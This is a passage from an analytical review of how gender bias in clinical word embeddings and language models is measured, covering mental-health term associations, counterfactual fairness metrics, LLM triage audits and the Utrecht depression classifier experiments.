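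For words from the names of mental disorders, the correlation between closeness to women and closeness to men stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 throughout the sixty years. For occupations, it rose from 0.83 in the 1960s to 0.94 in the 1990s. The high correlation for disorders suggests that they rank in much the same order on both measures. But the two rankings would also be identical if every disorder were closer to the female average by the same amount, so the test can't rule out an overall association with one gender.

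The quality of the embeddings also affects the results. Rios and colleagues checked each decade's vectors against doctors' ratings of how closely medical terms are related. Agreement was highest for the 1990s vectors, and they noticed that the coherence scores followed a similar pattern. Noise in a weaker embedding can disturb the two rankings differently, and the resulting difference between them looks like bias.

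Their third measure is the signed projection, which isn't divided by the length of the word's vector. In several decades, it placed words for addictive substances, such as "cannabis" and "nicotine", on the male side and "anorexia" and "dysmorphic" on the female side. "Depression", one of the 222 words on the list, isn't among the ten most male or ten most female words in any decade from the 1970s on. Rios and colleagues split the names of disorders into single words for the list, so "mathematics", from the name of a learning disorder, counts as a mental-health term and appears among the most male ones in two decades.

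### Analogies about mental illness

Straw and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, looked for bias with analogies. They used the Google News vectors to complete "man is to depression as woman is to ...", with the same arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen". The top result was "perinatal depression", with a cosine of 0.54, followed by two terms for depression after childbirth.

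This doesn't show whether depression leans female, because a strongly male "depression" could produce the same answer. The word nearest to the result would almost certainly be "depression" itself, and its absence from the answers suggests that the software excluded the words in the question, as such programs usually do. The next-best answers are kinds of depression that are also close to "woman", and perinatal depression is an obvious candidate for biological reasons.

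Straw and Callison-Burch also looked up the diagnosis closest to each gender word. It was bipolar disorder for "man" (cosine 0.115) and alcoholism for "woman" (0.098). The highest of just 20 random cosines in 300 dimensions would typically be about 0.11, so these matches may well be accidental. Straw and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their method can't establish statistical significance. When they repeated some of the analysis on GloVe vectors of different lengths, female family words were closer than male ones to "safe" at 50, 200 and 300 dimensions, but a similar pattern for "innocent" at 50 dimensions didn't hold consistently at the other two lengths.

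Their literature review is more informative. Only two of 52 papers on language processing in mental health had examined the embeddings or the model for bias.

### Does Clinical-BERT amplify the bias in its notes?

Soetan (2026) argues in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* that more balanced hospital notes are unlikely to be enough to correct a model's bias, because the bias comes mostly from the model rather than the notes. The audit inserts descriptions such as "black female" into 98 sentences from MIMIC-III and records the probability that Alsentzer's Clinical-BERT assigns to words such as "agitated", "refused" or "agreed". This reverses the procedure in *Hurtful Words*, which gives the model a condition and has it predict the gender.

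Soetan then checks whether each difference between groups has the same direction as the difference in how often the word occurs in the notes. The directions are opposite in 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%), and the audit classifies these as "bias amplification".

Amplification normally means making an existing difference larger. The audit, however, would classify a model that doubled a difference in its notes as reflecting them, and one that reversed the difference as amplifying it. The audit therefore tests for disagreement with the notes, some of which is expected by chance. If the directions in the model and the notes were unrelated, half of the findings would disagree on average, and at least 21 of 32 would disagree about 5.5% of the time. This figure assumes that the findings are independent, but several use the same word and the same count.

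The counts from the notes are also too small for some of these comparisons. The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which implies that 4.76 represents a single occurrence and that the sample has only about 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, the sample for Black patients has about 13,000 words. "Agreed" occurs there about seven times, a rate of 5.38, compared with 5.17 for White patients. With one fewer occurrence, the rate for Black patients would be lower than the rate for White patients, and two of the audit's contradictions would become agreements.

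Other numbers in the audit are inconsistent. It counts 32 significant findings but lists only 17. It reports that all 17 remained significant after correction for multiple testing. But two have p-values of 0.050, which could remain significant under this correction only if every test performed had been significant, and the audit mentions tests that were not. For "compliance", the main table gives a higher rate for Black patients than for White patients, but the appendix gives a lower one.

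Even with larger samples, the design couldn't show whether the model inherited bias from the notes or amplified it. Clinical-BERT was trained only on the text of the notes, not on the database fields that record each patient's race. Soetan acknowledges that descriptions like those in the test sentences may be rare in that text, and that the audit ignores context when it counts words. An association that contradicts the notes may also come from the model's earlier training on other text. Testing the model before its hospital training, as *Hurtful Words* did with SciBERT, would have helped to check this.

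The audit provides almost no evidence either way about gender. It splits the word counts by race only, so they can't be used to compare women's notes with men's. The only significant contrast between women and men of the same race is that "refused" is less likely for a White woman than for a White man (p = 0.043).

### One condition, several answers

Most of these studies say something about depression or mental illness, though they rarely score the same words in the same model.

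| Measure | Model | Words | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias with a gender label (Sogancioglu and Kaya) | BioWordVec, Clinical-BERT | depression symptoms | male |
| Direct bias with a gender label (same study) | word2vec, BERT | depression symptoms | female |
| Signed projection (Sogancioglu and colleagues) | Clinical-BERT | "depression" | male |
| Signed projection (same study) | Clinical-BERT | schizophrenia, bipolar disorder | female |
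| Log-probability score (*Hurtful Words*) | SciBERT | mental illness | female |
| Log-probability score (same study) | SciBERT trained on notes | mental illness | male |
| Embedding Coherence Test (Rios and colleagues) | word2vec on PubMed | mental disorders | not measured |

The measures agree, though less strongly than they first appear to, that BERT models trained on hospital notes lean male and those trained on general or scientific text lean female. The log-probability result is for mental illness as a whole, and one of its sentences is about schizophrenia, which leans slightly female in the signed projections. Nobody has published a separate log-probability score for depression. Both clinical models were also trained on the same Boston notes, so they don't provide independent evidence about clinical writing in general. BioWordVec and SciBERT lean in opposite directions, although both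 were trained on research papers.

Some disagreement is expected even within one model, because the model may barely use a vector's gender component when it predicts a missing word, or its prediction may depend on parts of the vector that the gender direction doesn't cover. The wording of the test sentence also affects the result. "X is a synonym of depression" resembles a dictionary entry, while a sentence that starts with a patient's age resembles a hospital note, where the model has learned to predict "man" or "woman" after the age. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) combines sentence templates with a gender direction because neither alone can measure how gender cues in a sentence change BERT's internal representation of gender.

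A proper comparison would apply all the measures to one model, using the same list of depression words, and then repeat this with a comparison list, such as words for heart disease. This is feasible for the clinical BERT in *Hurtful Words* because the model and code are public. If every measure associated the depression words with men, and did so more strongly than the heart disease words, the association would be specific to depression. If the association were just as strong for heart disease, it would reflect a general association between patients and men in the model.

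## How is unfairness in a clinical classifier measured, and how can the embedding's part be isolated?

Researchers can measure bias in a classifier by comparing its errors on notes about women with its errors on notes about men, or by changing the gender words in a note and checking whether the prediction changes. The two versions of the note form a counterfactual pair.

Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah built their test sets from such pairs. They copied each note and swapped its gendered terms, changing "he" to "she", "man" to "woman", "Sex: M" to "Sex: F" and so on, or the reverse. Their list has only six pairs of terms and leaves out "gentleman", "Mrs", "husband" and "wife", so a swapped note may use both "gentleman" and "she" for the same patient.

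### The measures on one set of counts

Suppose a depression classifier reads 200 made-up notes in both versions:

| Answer for female version / male version | 50 notes with depression | 150 notes without |
|---|---|---|
| yes / yes | 34 | 24 |
| yes / no | 6 | 6 |
| no / yes | 2 | 3 |
| no / no | 8 | 117 |

The classifier finds depression in 40 of the 50 true cases when the notes are female and in 36 when they are male. The usual measures follow from these counts:

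| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall gap | 40/50 − 36/50 | 0.08 |
| True positive rate ratio | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False negative rate ratio | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.71 |
| False positive rate ratio | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Demographic parity gap | 70/200 − 63/200 | 0.035 |
| Mismatch ratio | 17/200 | 0.085 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. The false negative rate is the share it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. The Utrecht group divides the smaller of the two genders' rates by the larger, so 1 means equality, and adds an F or M to show which gender the difference favours. Demographic parity requires the classifier to answer "yes" equally often for both genders, whether or not the answers are correct.

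The two Utrecht studies of classifiers use different ratios. Sogancioglu and Kaya report the false negative rate ratio, and the later study reports the true and false positive rate ratios. In the example, the same missed cases give a false negative rate ratio of 0.71 and a true positive rate ratio of 0.90. The gap between these two ratios grows as the classifier improves. If it missed one woman and two men out of 50 each, they would be 0.50 and 0.98.

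The parity gap and the mismatch ratio are both calculated from the same 17 changed answers. In twelve of them the classifier said "yes" only for the female version, and in five only for the male version. The mismatch ratio adds the two counts, (12 + 5)/200, and the parity gap subtracts one from the other, (12 − 5)/200. The parity gap would therefore be zero if the changes were evenly divided, however many answers changed.

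Counterfactual pairs can also fail to reveal unfairness. If doctors describe depression differently in women, a classifier may miss more of the real female cases even though it gives both versions of every note the same answer. Only a comparison between real women and real men would reveal this, but that comparison also picks up differences between the patients, for example if the women have more additional illnesses that make any single diagnosis harder to detect.

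### Which measure suits a diagnostic aid?

*Hurtful Words* prioritizes the recall gap because missing an illness is usually worse than raising a false alarm. It also argues that a classifier that always predicts "no" would have no gap in specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Such a classifier would have no recall gap either, because it would miss every ill patient. Gaps between groups can be zero even when a classifier fails everyone, so studies also have to report accuracy.

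Demographic parity is a poor target for diagnosis when diagnosis rates really differ between groups. In the Utrecht group's original depression notes, the diagnosis is more common among women, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 10 percentage points. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because both versions of a note have the same diagnosis.

According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, clinical studies most often require equal recall, or equal recall and specificity, and the choice between measures is a matter of policy. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) chose equal recall for UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary tract infection. Recall fits this purpose because UTICalc is meant to catch at least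 95% of infections, and so recommends a catheter at an estimated risk of just 2%.

Equal recall does not guarantee that patients end up better off. In 2022, UTICalc's developers dropped race as a predictor, added two new predictors and kept sex. Recall became more equal between Black children and others. The recommendation changed for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 others, but the overall rate of catheterisation stayed similar, as did the expected value of the outcomes, which Anderson and colleagues calculated from treatment costs.

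Treating women and men identically can be wrong. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease with separate formulas for women and men but, as *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* explains, without race. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated that a woman with average risk factors reaches a ten-year risk of 7.5%, a threshold for starting medication, at age 68, and a man at 63. A counterfactual test that changed only the sex of a 65-year-old with average risk factors would therefore count a mismatch, although the equations would be working as intended.

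There is a good case for identical treatment in phenotyping, although *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) suggests that researchers favour it partly because it is easy to measure and lets them ignore the context. For example, the Utrecht labels count an antidepressant prescription as depression. The prescription is still in the note after the pronouns change, so the correct label stays the same, even though depression is more common in women. The argument fails only for notes with sex-specific facts, where swapping the pronouns can result in a note about a man who has had a hysterectomy.

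Researchers can also write test cases in which sex should be irrelevant. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 such cases and asked four language models for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for the female and male versions contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of the cases, depending on the model. Some of this difference is random variation, as the lists overlapped less when the models ran at a more random setting. Comparing two sets of answers for the same sex would have shown how much of the difference was random.

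The two versions must also be the same in every other way. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added descriptions of race and sex to medical exam questions, and 20.3% of the answers changed. But the added text also gave an age, 45 by default, so a question about a newborn could begin with a description of a 45-year-old.

### Five language models in emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, compared several fairness measures on the same models. In emergency triage, a nurse gives each arriving patient a level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews took 9,368 emergency department cases from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-III data and turned each into a short description with age, gender, complaint, vital signs, history, medications and an invented first name.

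For 9,346 of the cases they made a second version with the other gender and a new name. The remaining 22 involved sex-specific conditions. Five language models assigned a level to every version under four different prompts, which gave 374,275 answers in total. The audit uses these measures, among others:

- The parity gap is the difference between women and men in the share of cases placed at level 1 or 2.
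- The flip rate is the share of pairs whose two versions get different levels, like the mismatch ratio.
- The F/M ratio is the number of flips that make the woman less urgent, divided by the number that make the man less urgent.
- The calibration gap compares women and men whom the model placed at the same level. It is the largest difference, over the five levels, in the share who were in fact hospitalised.

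The results below are for the standard prompt, except in the last column. The "blind" prompt leaves out name, age and gender and changes the pronouns to "they".

| Model | Parity gap | Calibration gap | F/M ratio | Flip rate | Flip rate, blind prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.021 | 0.013 | 1.34 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 2.15 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.004 | 0.025 | 1.11 | 9.9% | 4.8% |
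| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.92 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.92 | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews set their limits in advance, at 0.05 for parity, 0.03 for calibration and 5% for flips. All five models meet the limits for parity and calibration but not the one for flips.

DeepSeek shows most clearly how the measures can disagree. About 1,120 of its pairs flipped, with the woman rated less urgent in roughly 765 and the man in roughly 355. For chest pain, the split was 91 to 10. Yet DeepSeek's calibration gap is tied for the smallest of the five.

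A rough calculation shows why calibration misses this. The surplus of flips against women is about 410 pairs, or 4.4% of the total, so suppose that 44 of 1,000 women at level 2 move down a level and that half of them needed a hospital bed. If 58% of the original 1,000 needed one, the share rises to 58.4% among those who remain. The 44 women may wait longer, but the change of 0.4 percentage points is far below a three-point limit.

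Young and Matthews call this a "Chouldechova-style" conflict, after a proof that a score can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates across groups whose true outcome rates differ. They acknowledge that the proof applies to groups rather than pairs. The two versions of a case also share one patient and one outcome, so unequal true rates can't explain the conflict here.

The audit's flip rates are harder to interpret than Young and Matthews suggest. The blind prompt should make the two versions of a case identical, so any remaining flips are presumably random. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flip about as often with the blind prompt as with the standard one, or more often. Young and Matthews measured random variation directly by running 500 cases twice, but only with Gemini, where it was 0.4%. Nemotron is their most extreme example of parity without invariance, but it may simply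 be unstable and change its answers even when the patient's gender stays the same.

DeepSeek's F/M ratio is more reliable, because random flips should affect women and men equally often. With the blind prompt, the ratio was 1.00, as expected. Since some flips can be random, a flip rate needs a baseline from repeated runs. A support vector machine (SVM) with fixed word vectors, like those in the Utrecht studies, produces the same output for the same note every time, so its mismatches can't come from random variation between runs.

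Gemini's results also show that a model can score well on parity by giving nearly every case the same answer. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini placed 93% of cases at level 1. Its parity gap fell to 0.002 and its F/M ratio to 1.00, but its agreement with the nurses' ratings was close to zero.

### Four ways to train the same classifier

A mismatch shows that gender words affect the classifier's answer, but the effect may come from the embedding or from the training notes. In the Utrecht training set for alcohol abuse, 50 of the 60 positive notes are about men, while the 100 negative notes are evenly divided. A classifier could learn from these notes that "he" is a sign of alcohol abuse, whatever embedding it uses. The depression set avoids this problem with 90 notes for each combination of gender and label.

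To separate the two influences, the Utrecht group trained each classifier on four versions of its training notes and tested all four on the same counterfactual pairs.

| Training | Notes used | What an unbiased embedding should give |
|---|---|---|
| Original | as written | only the gender difference learned from the training notes |
| Swapped | female and male words exchanged | a difference of the same size in the opposite direction |
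| Neutralised | "he" and "she" become "patient", "his" and "her" become "its", "male" and "female" disappear | almost no mismatches |
| Augmented | original and swapped notes together | almost no mismatches |

Augmented training uses a female and a male version of every note, with the same label, so the classifier has little to gain from using the pronouns. The expected result is therefore the same whether or not the embedding is biased. Augmented training may remedy classifier bias, but it does not test the embedding.

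Results from the other three kinds of training can be checked against one another. Let E be the part of the gender difference that comes from the embedding and T the part that comes from the gender words in the training notes. To a first approximation, original training gives E + T, swapped training gives E − T and neutralised training gives E. If the recall gap favours men by 0.08 after original training and by 0.02 after swapped training, then E is 0.05 and T is 0.03. Neutralised training should then give a gap of about 0.05. A very different result would mean that E and T don't fully explain the gaps. The Utrecht papers compare directions and sizes informally but don't make this calculation.

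With balanced training notes, T should be close to zero. An unbiased embedding would then produce tiny differences in both the original and the swapped condition, and their directions would be random. Differences that keep the same direction after the swap are therefore evidence against the embedding only if they are large enough. The depression test in the 2023 study has 51 positive notes, so one changed answer moves recall by about two percentage points.

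### How a pronoun moves the score

For a linear classifier on averaged word vectors, we can calculate the effect of a pronoun exactly. Let x be the average of a note's n word vectors. The classifier multiplies x by a list of weights w and adds a constant b. It answers "depression" if the score w·x + b is above zero. Replacing "he" with "she" k times changes the average by (k/n)(v_she − v_he), where v_she and v_he are the two word vectors. The score therefore changes as follows:

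change in score = (k/n) × w·(v_she − v_he)

The answer changes only if this moves the score across zero, so the mismatch ratio also depends on how many notes score close to zero, which is unrelated to the embedding's gender associations.

The formula still holds after the rescaling that the Utrecht group applied to each entry of x, because this only changes the weights. But the group's software could select either a linear SVM or one of two kinds with curved boundaries. For a curved boundary, the formula is an approximation for small changes, and the weights differ for each note. It is even less exact for BERT, whose word vectors depend on the context.

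The next step is to see how w can acquire a gender component from notes without pronouns. The simplest linear classifier sets w to the average depression note minus the average note without depression. An SVM does something similar but relies mainly on notes near the boundary. Write d for v_she − v_he, p₊(u) for the share of words in the depression notes that are the word u, and p₋(u) for its share in the other notes. Then

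w·d = Σ [p₊(u) − p₋(u)] × (v_u·d)

where the sum runs over all words u. After neutralisation, "he" and "she" have a share of zero and drop out. But "depressed" is still there, and it is more common in the depression notes. If its vector leans male, it makes w·d negative. The classifier has then learned to count the male direction as a sign of depression without ever seeing a pronoun.

Unlike the direct-bias score, this sum keeps the signs and covers every word in the notes. It also gives more weight to words whose frequency differs more between the two groups of notes.

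### A worked example

In a simplified example, each word vector has two entries, gender and depression. "She" is (1, 0), "he" is (−1, 0) and every symptom word is (−0.3, 1), so all the symptom words lean male. All other words are (0, 0). In the neutralised training notes, symptom words make up 3% of the words in the depression notes and don't appear in the others. The average vector is (−0.009, 0.03) for the depression notes and (0, 0) for the others, so their difference is w = (−0.009, 0.03). The boundary lies halfway between the two averages.

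In the same 300-word note, which contains six pronouns, changing all six from "he" to "she" shifts the score by (6/300) × (−0.018) = −0.00036. Each symptom word adds about 0.00011, so the swap cancels out roughly three symptom words. The classifier needs five symptom words to predict depression if the note has no pronouns, three if the pronouns are "he", and seven if they are "she".

The gender leans vary across the table. "Other illness words" make up 3% of the training notes without depression and don't occur in the test note.

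| Symptom words | Other illness words | Direct-bias score of symptoms | Symptoms needed with "he" | Symptoms needed with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all lean male | neutral | 0.29 | 3 | 7 |
| half lean male, half female | neutral | 0.29 | 5 | 5 |
| all lean male | all lean male | 0.29 | 5 | 5 |
| neutral | all lean female | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The first three embeddings have the same direct-bias score, but only one leads to an unfair classifier. In the third row, a male lean shared by all illness words cancels out, which could matter for clinical embeddings that associate almost every diagnosis with men. In the last row, the symptom words have no gender lean, but the classifier still favours men because words for other illnesses lean female. To predict the classifier's behaviour, researchers would need the signed difference between positive and negative notes, which they can calculate from the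 training notes and the embedding.

### Does neutralised training isolate the embedding?

Neutralised training removes gender words from the training notes but not from the test notes. The classifier therefore cannot learn during training that "he" and "she" are irrelevant, as it might have from the original notes. The rescaling can make this worse. Without pronouns, the training notes vary less in the entries where "she" and "he" differ most, and dividing by this smaller spread gives the pronouns in the test notes more weight.

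Swapping almost any two words would have some effect under these conditions, because w is unlikely to be exactly at a right angle to the difference between their vectors. A useful control would be to remove "left" and "right" from the training notes and swap them in the test notes. If this caused as many mismatches as swapping "he" and "she", the mismatches would be little evidence of an effect specific to gender. The Utrecht studies have no such control.

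Neutralised notes may still reveal the patient's gender through words that aren't on the list. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah tested for this by training classifiers to predict gender from the depression notes. They measured unweighted average recall, the average of the recall for women and the recall for men. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

| Embedding | Trained on original notes | Trained on neutralised notes |
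|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| BioWordVec | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| BERT | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.97 | 0.33 |

They conclude that the neutralised notes retain too little information for a classifier to infer gender. But a classifier with no information should score about 0.50, and these classifiers score well below that. A classifier that scores 0.32 labels men's notes "female" 36 percentage points more often than women's notes, and reversing all its labels would raise the score to 0.68.

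Chance is an unlikely explanation. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* points out that the theoretical chance level assumes an infinite sample, and that small tests can stray from it. The test set here has 59 notes about women and 152 about men, so random guessing would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of such tests. All four results are far outside that range. The range would be wider if several notes describe the same patient, and the results aren't independent because they use the same notes.

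Below-chance scores don't always mean there is something to find. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* treats them as a lack of predictive skill, because they can occur in small samples with weak effects and because nobody knows the answers need reversing until the test results are in. They can also come from a mismatch between an experiment's design and its analysis. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging in which a classifier gets every answer wrong.

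In their example, conditions A and B each come first in two of four runs, and the measurement is 10 for whichever comes first and 20 for whichever comes second. If a run in which A came first is left out, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the other three, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the run left out, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. A and B have the same average across all four runs, but the strong effect of order leads the classifier to reverse the labels.

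The gender check also has a mismatch, because the researchers trained the classifier on neutralised notes and tested it on original ones. Family words might explain the reversed answers, though nobody has tested this. "Husband" appears mostly in notes about women and "wife" in notes about men, and neither is on the list of words to neutralise. A classifier could therefore learn that the direction from "wife" to "husband" indicates a female patient. In most embeddings, this is roughly the direction from "she" to "he", so when the pronouns return in the test notes, "he" would push the answer towards "female". Other words that were not neutralised, such as "gentleman", would work against this.

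A fairer check would also test on neutralised notes, but a classifier's failure to predict gender from them would be weak evidence that the information is gone. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) removed 20 gender words from about 1,300 clinical documents and fine-tuned BERT to predict the patient's gender. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance. After one pass through the training data, the coefficient was −0.06, compared with 0.94 when the words were left in, which would suggest that no gender information remained. After ten passes, it had risen to 0.88. With Clinical-BERT, it rose from 0.00 to 0.56.

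*Hurtful Words* reports a similar result. It trained a clinical BERT to hide gender from a second network. That network failed to detect gender, but a new classifier could still extract information about it. One classifier's failure to detect gender therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

The effect of gendered words left after neutralisation depends on the task. In the depression training set, women and men have the same share of positive notes, so words such as "husband" are of little use in predicting the label. In the sets for alcohol and substance abuse, most positive notes are about men, so the classifier can still learn a link between gender and the diagnosis from the leftover words. It then applies this link to "he" and "she", because their vectors in the embedding are related to those of the leftover words. For these two conditions, training on neutralised notes therefore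 doesn't separate the embedding's influence from that of the notes. The Utrecht group ran its gender check only on the depression notes.

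## What did the experiments on psychiatric notes find?

In both Utrecht studies, support vector machines (SVMs) trained on notes with the gender words removed predicted depression more often for the gender their embedding was biased towards. The direct-bias score was a poor guide to the size of this effect. BioWordVec had by far the highest score but few changed predictions, while the Google News vectors had less than half that score and the most changed predictions.

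Sogancioglu and Kaya used 672 notes from MIMIC-III that annotators had labelled either with depression or with no condition. They trained on 360 of these, 90 for each combination of gender and label, and tested on both gender versions of the other 312. They ran each experiment separately with an SVM, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

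Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah used the same collection of notes a year later and added three conditions. Each cell of the table gives the number of notes with the condition, followed by the number without it.

| Condition | Women, training | Men, training | Women, test | Men, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 20 / 39 | 31 / 121 |
| Other psychiatric disorders | 55 / 55 | 55 / 55 | 17 / 41 | 15 / 112 |
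| Alcohol abuse | 10 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 3 / 47 | 44 / 116 |
| Substance abuse | 10 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 2 / 47 | 13 / 116 |

Some of these counts are puzzling. The depression set has 571 notes, 101 fewer than in the first study, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. All four sets supposedly use the notes labelled "None" as negative examples, yet the depression set has 340 of these and the other three have 263 each.

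All the notes come from one hospital, and the collection focuses on patients who were often readmitted, so one patient can contribute several notes. The 2023 paper describes splitting the notes at random, so some patients may appear in both the training and test sets. The test notes therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of notes from different patients would.

The classifiers were not very accurate. When trained on the original notes, they had macro-averaged F1 scores (the mean of the F1 scores for patients with and without the condition) between 0.57 and 0.77. On the depression test, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 0.43.

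### How often did a change of pronouns change the answer?

The next table shows the mismatch ratios of the 2023 SVMs as percentages. F means the classifier output "yes" more often for the female versions, and M means it did so for the male versions.

| Condition | Training | word2vec | BioWordVec | BERT | Clinical-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | original | 4 F | 1 M | 0 | 1 M |
| | swapped | 5 F | 2 M | 2 F | 1 F |
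| | neutralised | 25 F | 3 M | 2 F | 7 M |
| | augmented | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 M |
| Other psychiatric | original | 2 F | 4 F | 1 F | 5 F |
| | swapped | 4 F | 1 F | 3 F | 6 M |
| | neutralised | 4 F | 3 F | 1 F | 8 F |
| | augmented | 0 | 2 M | 0 | 1 M |
| Alcohol abuse | original | 8 M | 7 M | 14 M | 7 M |
| | swapped | 13 F | 1 F | 11 F | 6 F |
| | neutralised | 2 F | 2 M | 3 F | 1 M |
| | augmented | 0 | 0 | 1 M | 0 |
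| Substance abuse | original | 3 M | 2 M | 10 M | 4 M |
| | swapped | 6 F | 1 F | 11 F | 3 F |
| | neutralised | 6 F | 1 M | 1 F | 3 M |
| | augmented | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 M |

Among the classifiers with original training, the one for alcohol abuse using general BERT was the most sensitive to gender words. Changing only those words changed its answer for 30 of the 210 notes (14%). The published true and false positive ratios suggest that roughly 20 of these 30 notes were about patients who did not abuse alcohol, and that the classifier flagged them only in the male version. In most of the others, the patient did abuse alcohol, and the classifier missed it only in the female version.

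For depression, Sogancioglu and Kaya report that the answer changed in 10 to 30 of 312 pairs (3% to 10%) after original training. The 2023 study reports changes in 0% to 4% of pairs.

In one depressed patient's note, a small difference in the estimated probability of depression changed the diagnosis. Using the Google News vectors and original training, the classifier estimated that probability at 0.51 for the female version of the note and 0.48 for the male version, so it diagnosed only the female version correctly. The estimates were 0.64 and 0.48 after neutralised training, and 0.51 for both versions after augmented training. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah examined the note with LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, and found that the classifiers with original and neutralised training had relied partly on the pronouns.

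### Did the depression classifiers follow the embedding's lean?

After neutralised training, the SVM for depression favoured women when it used word2vec or BERT and men when it used BioWordVec or Clinical-BERT. In each case, the favoured gender matched the F or M label on the embedding's direct-bias score. The earlier study found the same four matches and also reports results for the other two algorithms. The table shows the earlier study's false negative rate ratios, with a letter for the gender with fewer missed cases.

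| Embedding (lean) | SVM, original | SVM, neutralised | Forest, original | Forest, neutralised | Network, original | Network, neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioWordVec (M) | 0.90 M | 0.72 M | 0.88 M | 0.79 M | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clinical-BERT (M) | 0.81 F | 0.62 M | 0.93 F | 0.92 M | 0.93 F | 0.92 M |
| word2vec (F) | 0.90 F | 0.36 F | 0.91 F | 0.88 F | 0.61 F | 0.37 F |
| BERT (F) | 0.95 F | 0.76 F | 0.97 M | 1.00 | 0.96 F | 0.87 F |

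Ten of the twelve neutralised results match the direction of the embedding's bias. The other two, BERT with the random forest and BioWordVec with the neural network, are ties.

The match is much weaker for classifiers trained on the original notes, which is how a hospital would normally train them. Seven of those twelve results match the embedding's lean, four contradict it and one is a tie. Clinical-BERT leans male, but all three of its classifiers favoured women. When the researchers swapped the gender words in the training notes, all three favoured men. The gender words in the training notes therefore seem to have mattered more than the embedding, even though the labels were balanced. In the 2023 study, by contrast, the Clinical-BERT classifier favoured men when trained on the original notes and women when trained on the swapped ones, but each difference came from only two or three notes.

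One sentence in the 2023 paper reports consistently lower true and false positive rates for the gender that the embedding leans towards, but the paper's table shows higher rates. The conclusion matches the table, describing more positive predictions for that gender. The mistake may have come from adapting the 2022 text, which correctly reports lower false *negative* rates. A lower false negative rate means a higher true positive rate, so the 2023 sentence should have reported higher rates.

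If each direction were a coin toss, all four would match by chance once in 16 times. The second study adds little evidence because it uses the same embeddings and notes from the same collection. Some of the individual directions are also uncertain. BERT's 2% after neutralised training is four or five notes. Even if all of them changed in the same direction, a fair coin would give an equally one-sided result 12.5% of the time for four notes and about 6% for five.

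The word2vec result is much too large to be chance, because the classifier's answer differed between the female and male versions of about 53 of the 211 notes. But the word "favoured" is misleading. The published ratios and F1 score are consistent with a classifier that found about 90% of the depression cases in the female versions and 63% in the male ones, and wrongly flagged about half of the other notes in the female versions and a quarter in the male ones. In that case, around 40 of the 53 changed answers would be false alarms. Whether this helps or harms women depends on what happens after the classifier flags a note.

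The direction of the bias also depends on the condition. For other psychiatric disorders, the classifiers favoured women with all four embeddings after neutralised training, the opposite of what the depression scores would have predicted for BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT. Words for these disorders may differ in gender bias from words for depression, since schizophrenia and bipolar disorder had slightly female projections in both embeddings in the 2021 study, though within the range expected by chance.

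### Did a higher score mean a larger effect?

If the direct-bias score predicted the size of the effect, BioWordVec should have had the most mismatches after neutralised training.

| Embedding | Direct-bias score | Rank | Mismatch ratio, neutralised | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.04 | 2.5 | 7% | 3 |
| word2vec | 0.04 | 2.5 | 25% | 4 |
| BioWordVec | 0.09 | 4 | 3% | 2 |

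Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). To calculate it, subtract the average rank of 2.5 from every rank, multiply the two results for each embedding and add up the products:

(−1.5)(−1.5) + (0)(0.5) + (0)(1.5) + (1.5)(−0.5) = 1.5

Dividing by √(4.5 × 5), where 4.5 and 5 are the sums of squared differences from the mean rank in the two rankings, gives a correlation of 0.32. This weak positive correlation depends on a handful of notes, since BioWordVec's 3% is six or seven notes and BERT's 2% is four or five. If these two embeddings swapped places in the mismatch ranking, the correlation would be −0.32.

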